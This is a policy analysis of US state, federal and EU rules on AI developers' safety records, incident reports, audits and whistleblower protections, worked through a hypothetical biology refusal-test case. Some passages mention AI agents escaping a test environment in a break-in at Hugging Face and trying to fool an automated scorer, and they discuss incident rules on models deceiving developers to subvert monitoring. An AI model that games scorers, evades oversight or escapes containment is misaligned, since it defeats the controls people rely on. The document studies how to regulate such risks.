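The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold was ten times the EU's. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. The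 state's attorney general could have read that copy on request, and an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

The revision dates could have been useful evidence. Suppose the protocol in the biology case allowed refusals to fail at most 2 per cent of the time, and managers raised the limit to 6 per cent in the week after the researcher's test. Anyone who read only the final version would think the launch was routine, but an investigator with the dated revisions could see that the company had changed the rule to fit the result.

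SB 1047 also required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for the same period. If the refusal test was part of the developer's assessment, the developer would have had to keep the 200 questions and the scores for five years after the model was no longer available. The requirement did not cover arguments about the results, so the two engineers' objection could still have been lost.

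Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill selected models only by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. Neither argument was against keeping test records, but the veto blocked that requirement along with the rest of the bill.

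Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill that followed, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch.

### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

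All three concern catastrophic risk, which they all define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

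| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must write | Safety framework, transparency report for each new model, summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California; framework from 2028 |
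| Retention | Five years for information redacted from published documents | Same | Same, plus the auditor's report for as long as a model is deployed and five more years |
| Published | Framework and transparency reports | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 |
| Sent to the state | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
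| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework, unless reasonable and made in good faith | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

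Some descriptions of New York's law still rely on its first text. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it covers only models costing more than $100 million to train and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 casualties. The legislature has since replaced both figures with those in California's law.

The transparency report is the document most likely to mention the biology test. A large developer must publish it by the time it releases the model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the company's framework calls for, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The company may put this information in its ordinary system card. Unlike a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, the company does not have to explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

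A developer must also follow its own framework or face a penalty, which turns its voluntary promises into duties, including any promise to keep records. If a framework promises to archive every biology test for ten years, California can fine the company for deleting one early. But no state requires a developer to make that promise, and the threat of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to remove it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the example of the raised failure limit, the public would learn of the change, though possibly after the launch.

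The penalty clauses have two gaps. They apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements. Their list of violations that can lead to a fine also omits failing to retain information. An attorney general could argue that a developer that destroyed the redacted parts of a report had never published a "compliant" document, but the laws do not expressly provide for this.

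### Which incidents count

An event usually counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody has been hurt. The term covers theft of a model, or loss of control of one, that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only near miss a developer must report is a model deceiving it to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

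That definition is hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if it met the test for deception. Many of the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which might count as subverting the company's monitoring. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a score is not evading control, or that the episode did not show a greater chance of a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. The ten answers in the biology case are easier to classify. They hurt nobody and involved no deception, so they do not count as an incident under any of the three laws.

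The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem in its comments on a proposed federal framework, noting that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 and that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. The states have at least written a definition, but a company must decide for itself whether a risk has increased "materially". It usually has to decide within days, and it has an interest in concluding that the risk has not.

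New York and Illinois start the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learns enough facts to justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That wording makes it harder to postpone a report by declining to reach a conclusion. California allows 15 days from discovery. The first report can be brief in all three states, with the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The EU's Code calls for much more, including a root cause analysis and five years of incident records.

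### What New York removed

The first version of New York's law would have required developers to keep much more of the evidence. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed that June, adopted two of SB 1047's main ideas about records. A developer would have had to keep its unredacted safety protocol, with dated revisions, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. For the same period, it would have had to keep enough detail about its tests and results for others to repeat the tests.

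An amendment removed both duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The only retention rule left is the five-year period for redacted information.

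The amendment changed other terms that affect records:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.
- State officials lost the right to see a nearly unredacted protocol on request.
- The ban on knowingly misleading "statements or omissions" in the required documents became a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

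The last change makes misleading statements easier to punish but plain omissions harder. The new ban covers what a developer says anywhere, such as in an interview, and the state no longer has to prove that the company knew a statement was misleading. But if the developer's report never mentions biology, the attorney general has to show that the omission made something else in the report misleading.

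An earlier draft of the bill in the New York State Legislature required annual audits and entitled auditors to unredacted material. New York dropped the audit requirement before the bill first passed. Illinois later adopted a similar rule, so the same companies may still face audits.

New York could make up for some of what the amendments removed without another vote. The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting requirements, including requirements to report what happened after an incident. If the office required developers to send it their detailed test results, the state would have a copy even if the company deleted its own. But the office has no express power to make developers keep their internal messages.

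### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York and Illinois have copied this requirement. A state could learn from these summaries about a danger in a research model that the developer never intends to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

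The word "any" limits the duty considerably, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The developer must still describe in its framework how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and must follow that framework. But it can choose how often to carry out an assessment and which models to include.

Quarterly summaries can also come too late. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and a period that long can fall entirely between two summaries. In the biology case, the state might receive its first summary after customers already had the model. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a report at the start of internal use, which would avoid this delay.

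California lets a developer choose a different reasonable schedule for its summaries by telling the office in writing. New York requires its office to agree to the change, so the office could refuse a company that wants to report only once a year. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. In Illinois, both the state's emergency agency and the attorney general may see them, and New York's office may pass them to other authorities. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Its law has no express rule for sending the summaries to the attorney general, the only official who can seek a penalty under it.

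A summary also contains only what the developer selects. The developer could report that "safeguards reduced biological risk to an acceptable level" without giving their failure rate, although it would risk a penalty if the sentence was misleading. SB 53 gives California's office no express right to ask for the assessment behind the summary.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or working with experts in frontier model safety.

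The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. No other part of the three laws gives an outsider so much access to a developer's files. In the biology case, an auditor could compare the sentence "refusals held up across most prompts" with the test log and ask what happened to the ten answers.

The auditor judges whether the company substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and statements, and assesses its internal controls. METR calls this a procedural audit, because the law does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. If the company promised in its framework only that senior managers would "consider" test results before a launch, the auditor would need to establish that they had considered the 5 per cent failure rate in the earlier example, but not that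 they were right to accept it.

Even so, checking that promise requires evidence of the managers' discussion. If the company kept no notes, a careful auditor should report that it could not verify the process, which gives the developer a reason to keep some record of its decisions. This may be the law's most useful effect on records of deliberation, provided auditors insist on seeing documents and don't settle for an interview with the head of the release team.

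The developer may also have deleted some of the material before the audit. A company that releases a model in February and is audited in November can lawfully erase the February chat messages months before the audit. The law requires the developer to keep the audit report, but not the files the auditor examined. For security reasons, the developer may also stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. If the developer later deletes a test log, the auditor's description of it may be the only evidence left.

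The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version, which it must also send to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The full version stays with the developer, though a plaintiff might obtain it through discovery. The developer would find it hard to claim attorney-client privilege because the law requires the report and an outsider writes it.

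### The biology case under each state law

The five-part test of content, retention, access, accuracy and penalty gives nearly the same answers in all three states.

The content rules cover the refusal test only if it is an assessment under the developer's framework. A formal test of help with biological weapons almost certainly is, but one researcher's 200 questions may not be. The developer could also say that it does not yet know whether the ten answers count as "expert-level assistance" under the laws. If biologists found that the same information was available in textbooks, the answers would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer therefore has some reason to have the answers checked, since a reassuring result would remove the problem, but it has a reason to avoid the check if it expects bad news.

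None of the laws requires a record of the two engineers' objection. A framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments before a launch, and a developer could use it to promise to record any dissent. All three states could then enforce that promise. But a framework that names only the executive who approves each release would also satisfy the law.

The retention rule covers only what a developer redacts, so a vaguer transparency report carries a lighter duty. If the developer includes the failure rate in the report and redacts it as a security risk, it must keep the figure for five years. If it instead writes that refusals "held up across most prompts" and omits the figure, it has redacted nothing and need not keep anything. Illinois adds the audit report, which might preserve the failure rate if the auditor chose to include it.

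The public gets the transparency report, and the state gets summaries. Only Illinois sends anyone to look at the underlying files. In California and New York, officials would have to use their general investigative powers to see those files, and would first need a reason to suspect a problem. A member of the company's risk staff could give them that reason, since SB 53 protects such employees when they report a serious danger to the attorney general.

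The accuracy rule is the strongest part of these laws. It bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so a true sentence about "most prompts" could break the rule if it would lead readers to think the model was safe. The EU's Code does not attach a fine to the same sentence in a model report. But the developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and the state would need evidence of what its writers knew when they wrote it. That evidence is in the test log and internal messages, which the company may have deleted. Without a retention rule, an accuracy rule is hardest to enforce against the companies that keep the fewest records.

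The defence may persuade some companies to keep more records. If a developer had biologists review the ten answers and recorded their view that the answers were harmless, it could use that record to show that its public statement was reasonable. Without that record, it would have to rely on its employees' memories.

### Would a $1 million fine change the decision?

In the earlier worked example, a written warning is worth $4 million to the company, but the company is still better off financially not writing it unless the expected penalty for having no record is more than $6 million. A $1 million fine is too small even if the state is certain to catch the company. If the state catches one missing record in ten, the expected penalty from that fine is only $100,000.

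A $1 million fine, even if certain to be imposed, would change the company's decision only when the expected costs of writing the warning and of staying silent were already close. With the same 5 per cent chance of discovery, the extra payout would have to be between $80 million and $100 million. Below that range the company would write the warning even without the fine, and above it the company would stay silent despite the fine.

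| Maximum fine | Source | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | All three laws, first violation | Not possible |
| $3 million | New York and Illinois, later violations | Not possible |
| $10 million | New York's first text, first violation | More than 60% |
| $30 million | New York's first text, later violations | More than 20% |

The comparison makes the present laws look stronger than they are, because they set no fine for failing to write a warning. Their fines apply to missing or defective reports, misleading statements and broken promises. If the researcher phones her manager instead of sending an email, neither she nor the company breaks any of these rules, so the expected penalty is zero. The first version of New York's law did apply its larger fines to failing to record tests, but not to failing to record objections.

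The real penalty could exceed $1 million. A state might treat each misleading document as a separate violation, and three violations in New York could cost $7 million. An attorney general's lawsuit would also bring subpoenas, bad publicity and evidence that injured people could use in their own cases. These costs may be much greater than the fine for a company about to sell shares or win a government contract. They are also harder to predict, and they fall mainly on companies that have left enough evidence for the state to build a case.

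The $1 million fine is small for the companies it covers. It equals 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer qualifies as large. The EU can fine a developer of that size €15 million or more.

### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would give outsiders more access to developers. None was law in early December 2026.

The most detailed public text is the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That version set duties by developer size. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on the bill, explains that every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, register and undergo an annual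 audit. The very largest, roughly five companies, would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess them continuously.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines the tiers partly by spending. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These definitions would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue test exempts from most duties.

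The private assessors would also have a broader task than Illinois's auditors. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines their assessment as a review of the "adequacy" of a developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring. An Illinois auditor would check whether managers had followed the company's procedure for reviewing the 5 per cent failure rate. An assessor under the July text could also ask whether that procedure was adequate, and would find it difficult to tell without knowing that two engineers had objected and what happened next.

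Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the revised version with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

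A power to block releases could improve records more than a fine would. A developer that needs approval has to persuade the regulator, who can withhold it if the file is incomplete. If a launch would earn $3 million a day, a delay of just over two days costs more than the $6 million in the worked example. But the company would still decide what to put in the file, and would have a strong incentive to present the decision as unanimous.

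Evaluators inside the company might learn about the disagreement in person. The groups that OpenAI invited in this autumn cannot read its internal Slack and depend on the company for further access. Government evaluators with a legal right to be there would be in a stronger position, but how much they could learn would depend on whether Congress let them read internal messages and question staff, or only test models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028.

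All of these systems need enough skilled officials. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises an earlier plan that required a federal testing centre to evaluate each model before release but gave it no power to stop the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Under such a plan, an understaffed regulator would let models through without anyone reading the file. A rule that requires approval avoids this but delays safe models whenever officials fall behind.

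### Anthropic's proposal

In July 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and system cards, keep their frameworks for five years, and face legal liability for lying about whether they had followed them. The proposal resembles the law that California passed two months later, which Anthropic endorsed.

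Anthropic's rule that developers keep their frameworks for five years would preserve little that is now at risk. Developers publish these documents, so anyone can save a copy, and SB 53 already requires a company to keep the parts it redacts. The New York legislature had voted the month before to make developers keep their test records as well. In the biology case, a plaintiff would need both the promise that refusals would fail no more than 2 per cent of the time, which Anthropic's rule would preserve, and the evidence that they failed 5 per cent of the time, which New York's would have preserved.

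### Objections from developers and the federal government

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter to the bill's author. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competitiveness, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has since endorsed the three states' nearly identical laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". By then the states had dropped the duty to keep test records, but they had also dropped much else that developers disliked, so OpenAI's change of position is weak evidence that it objected to record-keeping in particular.

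The California, New York and Illinois laws share their definitions and most of their wording, so the complaint that companies must follow a different law in every state is weaker here than it is in general. A developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and can publish the same framework in all three states. California and New York may accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, and Illinois must do so if the federal rule also requires independent audits. The audit is the one large extra cost, and it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

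Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law that regulates AI developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government is concerned that overregulation discourages AI development. In an executive order signed in December 2025, President Trump argued that fifty different sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups and that some states were regulating conduct beyond their borders. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

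The point about start-ups has little force against these three laws, since a company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of them. The point about borders is more serious, because a rule made in California or Illinois affects how a company documents a model that people use in all fifty states, and voters elsewhere had no say in it. Congress could settle this with a national rule, but until it does, striking down the state laws would leave developers with no specific duty to document catastrophic risk for any American authority.

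The order also asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. This objection bears directly on record-keeping rules, and it has some support in the courts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making online services write reports on whether their products might expose children to harmful content. Companies had to show the reports only to the attorney general, but the court reasoned that the state was still making them give opinions on a disputed subject and act as its censors.

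A duty to record test results is easier to defend than the duty in that case, because a failure rate is a fact about a product and the state is not trying to control what anyone reads. A duty to assess in writing whether a model's risks are acceptable, as the EU's Code requires, is closer to what the court rejected. The two engineers' objection is an opinion, but they have already expressed it, so if it is in an email, requiring the company to keep that email would not force anyone to say anything new. A rule requiring companies to keep the messages behind a release decision may therefore be less vulnerable to this challenge than a duty to write a new account of the decision. None of the three states has such a retention rule.

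## Whistleblowers and their access to regulators

When a company never writes a warning down, or lawfully deletes it, the people who gave and heard the warning may still remember it. A whistleblower, a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it, can therefore supply some of the missing information. In the biology case, the researcher could tell an official that she phoned her manager about the ten dangerous answers and that he chose to go ahead. A colleague could report that the manager refused his request for money to have biologists check those answers. A demand for documents would reveal neither fact, because nobody recorded the call and the study never began.

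A whistleblower's memory is weaker evidence than a dated email, because people forget and someone who has lost a job may describe an old employer harshly. But a whistleblower can tell officials which records to ask for. The European Commission can ask a developer whether anyone advised against a release, and California's attorney general can subpoena a test log, but neither is likely to do so without knowing about the disagreement or the test. If the company's chat system deletes messages after 60 days, a tip in the first month might prompt officials to demand them before they are deleted.

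### Five features of a protected disclosure

Most American employers may dismiss staff for almost any reason. An employee who contacts a regulator therefore needs a law against retaliation, which means punishing someone for a report by dismissal, demotion or other means. A protected disclosure is a report that such a law covers. Five features decide whether it does and how much the protection is worth:

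1. Person: whether the law covers only employees, or also contractors and former staff.
2. Subject: whether the report must concern a breach of the law, or may concern a danger that is legal.
3. Recipient: whether the person may tell a manager, a regulator, a legislator or the public.
4. Belief: how much reason the person needs for thinking the report is true.
5. Remedy: what the person can get if the employer retaliates anyway.

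The table applies them to California's general whistleblower law, the AI law SB 53, the EU's rules and a bill in the US Congress.

| | California's general law | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
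| Subject | A breach of the law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Recipient | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague able to investigate | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague able to investigate | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in limited cases | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior |
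| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Remedy | Damages, court orders and a fine of up to $10,000 | Much the same | Set by each country, within EU minimum rules | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

Under all four, the researcher keeps her protection if she had good reason to think her company was breaking the law, even if a court later decides it was not.

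### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

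No American law limits how often a model may answer dangerous biology questions. California's general law would have protected a researcher who reported a 5 per cent failure rate in 2024 only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken some other rule. If she could not name one, the company could have dismissed her for the report.

Other whistleblower laws have for years covered reports of dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, cite federal statutes protecting government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and railway workers who report a hazardous condition. State laws mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, name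 New York as the exception. Bullock and Arnold note that Illinois also protects reports of dangers that are legal. Britain's 1998 whistleblower law covers reports of a likely danger to any individual's health or safety, which could help DeepMind's London staff if they report to a suitable authority.

A transparency law can narrow the gap indirectly. Under SB 53, a large developer that promised a failure rate of at most 2 per cent in its safety framework would break the law by releasing a model with a 5 per cent failure rate, and any employee in California could report it. An employee could also report a misleading public statement, such as "refusals held up across most prompts".

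If staff are protected only when they report breaches of the company's own framework, a vague framework leaves them less to report. Bullock and Arnold made this objection to a draft report by California's expert group, which seemed to suggest protecting reports of risks that break no law only when the company had broken its own policies. They warned that companies would respond by adopting weaker policies. SB 53 avoids that restriction for employees who work on risk, but protection for most other staff still depends on what the company has promised.

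### California's SB 53

SB 53 adds protection for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", who may report a danger even if it breaks no law. The researcher who ran the refusal test probably qualifies, but the two engineers who wanted to postpone the launch may not. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a court could read the phrase broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of a safety team.

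Contractors have no such protection. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed them from the bill, although developers often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses. A contractor might find the ten dangerous answers and lose her next contract for reporting them.

The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned the attorney general in June 2026 that agents could escape the company's test environment. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale, and the break-in at Hugging Face the next month killed nobody. In the biology case, the researcher has to judge whether ten answers that no biologist has checked could help someone cause a mass outbreak. A manager who refuses to pay a biologist to check them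 also makes it harder for her to show that her belief was reasonable.

A covered employee may report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee who can investigate it. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risk. She can report to that office only if she suspects a breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, and finds no express protection for employees who tell the public, even when the danger is imminent.

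Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report what it is doing about it, according to the text published by FindLaw. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice posted in the workplace or in writing at least once a year. Officers and directors not accused in a report must see it and the company's response at least once a quarter, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

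This channel could add more to the written record than most of the law's documentation rules. SB 53 does not require anyone to record the engineers' objection to the launch. But if one of them is a covered employee and sends it through the channel, the company has to show it to its directors, who cannot easily claim later that they weren't told. In a case about punitive damages, that would be valuable evidence of what senior people knew. However, SB 53 does not specify how long companies must keep these reports, and the directors may not see the objection until a quarterly meeting after the launch.

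The promise of anonymity is also limited. Only a few people may know about the biology test, and the law does not expressly stop managers from trying to work out who reported it. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief to be protected against retaliation. If she reports in good faith but without reasonable cause and a manager identifies her, she may have no claim under SB 53 even though she used the channel properly.

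An employee who sues has a fairly good chance of winning on the question of motive, because once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A company with no dated record of poor work will struggle to do that. She can also ask for a court order against the retaliation. The lawsuit is a stronger deterrent than the official fine, which is only $10,000.

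Even a protected report may achieve little if nobody at the attorney general's office understands it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert, because it would have to assess claims that a model could help build a biological weapon. One expert could recognise a serious report but would probably need outside biologists to check the model's answers.

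### The European Union

The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies may use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This makes the tool more useful than an anonymous letter, because officials could ask the whistleblower for the name of the person who approved a launch and the location of the company's test results. The AI Office also takes complaints from the general public, who must give their names.

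The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). During the tool's first eight months, people who used it therefore had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

The Directive sets minimum rules that each member state puts into its own law. It protects current and former workers, job applicants, and colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish. A worker can go to a public authority without telling the company first. If the company then dismisses her, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. She may also go to the public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent.

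The report must still concern a breach of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger is probably in breach. The researcher could report that the company released the model without having anyone check the ten answers. She would not need to show that those answers might injure more than 50 people.

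Most frontier developers employ their researchers in the United States, where this protection is hard to use. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office because her company sells its model in Europe. If the company dismissed her for it, she would probably have to sue in California, whose general whistleblower law protects reports of breaches of federal, state and local rules but does not mention European ones. She would be safer if the conduct she reported also violated SB 53.

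### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill's referral to a Senate committee on 15 May as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and the protections were not yet law.

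The U.S. Senate bill would cover contractors nationwide, whom SB 53 leaves out, and has no 50-casualty threshold. A person could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2025). Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but criticize it in detail in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Their most important objection concerns dangers that break no law. The bill protects a report about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, so the whistleblower may have to show both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. In the biology case, the company could say that it held two meetings and added a warning to the model's instructions. The researcher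 would then have to argue that a response she may not have seen was inadequate. Removing the words "failure to appropriately respond" would avoid this argument and bring the bill into line with the law for federal employees.

Three other gaps in the bill affect records of AI risk. The bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so it might not protect someone who reports a misleading statement under SB 53. It also omits staff of outside evaluators that have no paid contract with the developer. An investigator from METR, which took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face attack, could see that a company had withheld transcripts, yet have no claim if the company ended METR's access. Finally, the bill does not mention equity, which may be worth much more to an AI researcher than double her salary.

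Retaliation cases also reveal less than a trial would. The Labor Department, which would receive complaints under the bill, already handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. In the 2023 financial year, 891 cases ended favourably for employees, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). The department found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated in 23 of them. The other 868 were settlements, which can compensate an employee without establishing what her company did about her warning.

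### Contracts that silence

A company's employment contracts can discourage employees from reporting to a regulator. If a contract forbids an employee to disclose anything about the company, she may assume that this includes telling a regulator. In most cases a court would not enforce the contract against her, but she would need a lawyer to tell her that.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. A company can break the rule just by imposing a restrictive agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement and no employee wanted to report anything. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reports, 11 of them in the 2024 financial year. The largest penalty was $18 million, paid by J.P. Morgan's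 brokerage business over agreements with clients.

The federal AI bill is weaker on this point. It would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report, but would not punish the company for using it. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already taken the risk of reporting. SB 53 is closer to the SEC's rule. Under the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This applies even if nobody has enforced the contract, but the fine of up to $10,000 is far below the SEC's largest penalty.

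GAO interviewed specialists from six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers, and most of them said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements can deter people from reporting. This is plausible, since few employees know which clauses a court would enforce. Some specialists said that fear of a costly legal battle can also deter people. But GAO did not count how many reports such agreements had prevented, so its evidence is weaker than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they cite it as having found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable.

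Rule 21F-17 applies to AI concerns only when they fall under securities law. An employee who thinks her company has lied to investors about its safety tests can go to the SEC. If she thinks it has misled customers, she would naturally go to the Federal Trade Commission, but GAO says the FTC has no power to protect her from retaliation. None of these rules protects public criticism of the company, so a non-disparagement clause could still prevent it.

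### Taking and showing documents

Officials are more likely to believe a whistleblower who has a document, but taking one can expose her to a lawsuit for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity also covers contractors. A company that doesn't mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee it sues under the Act.

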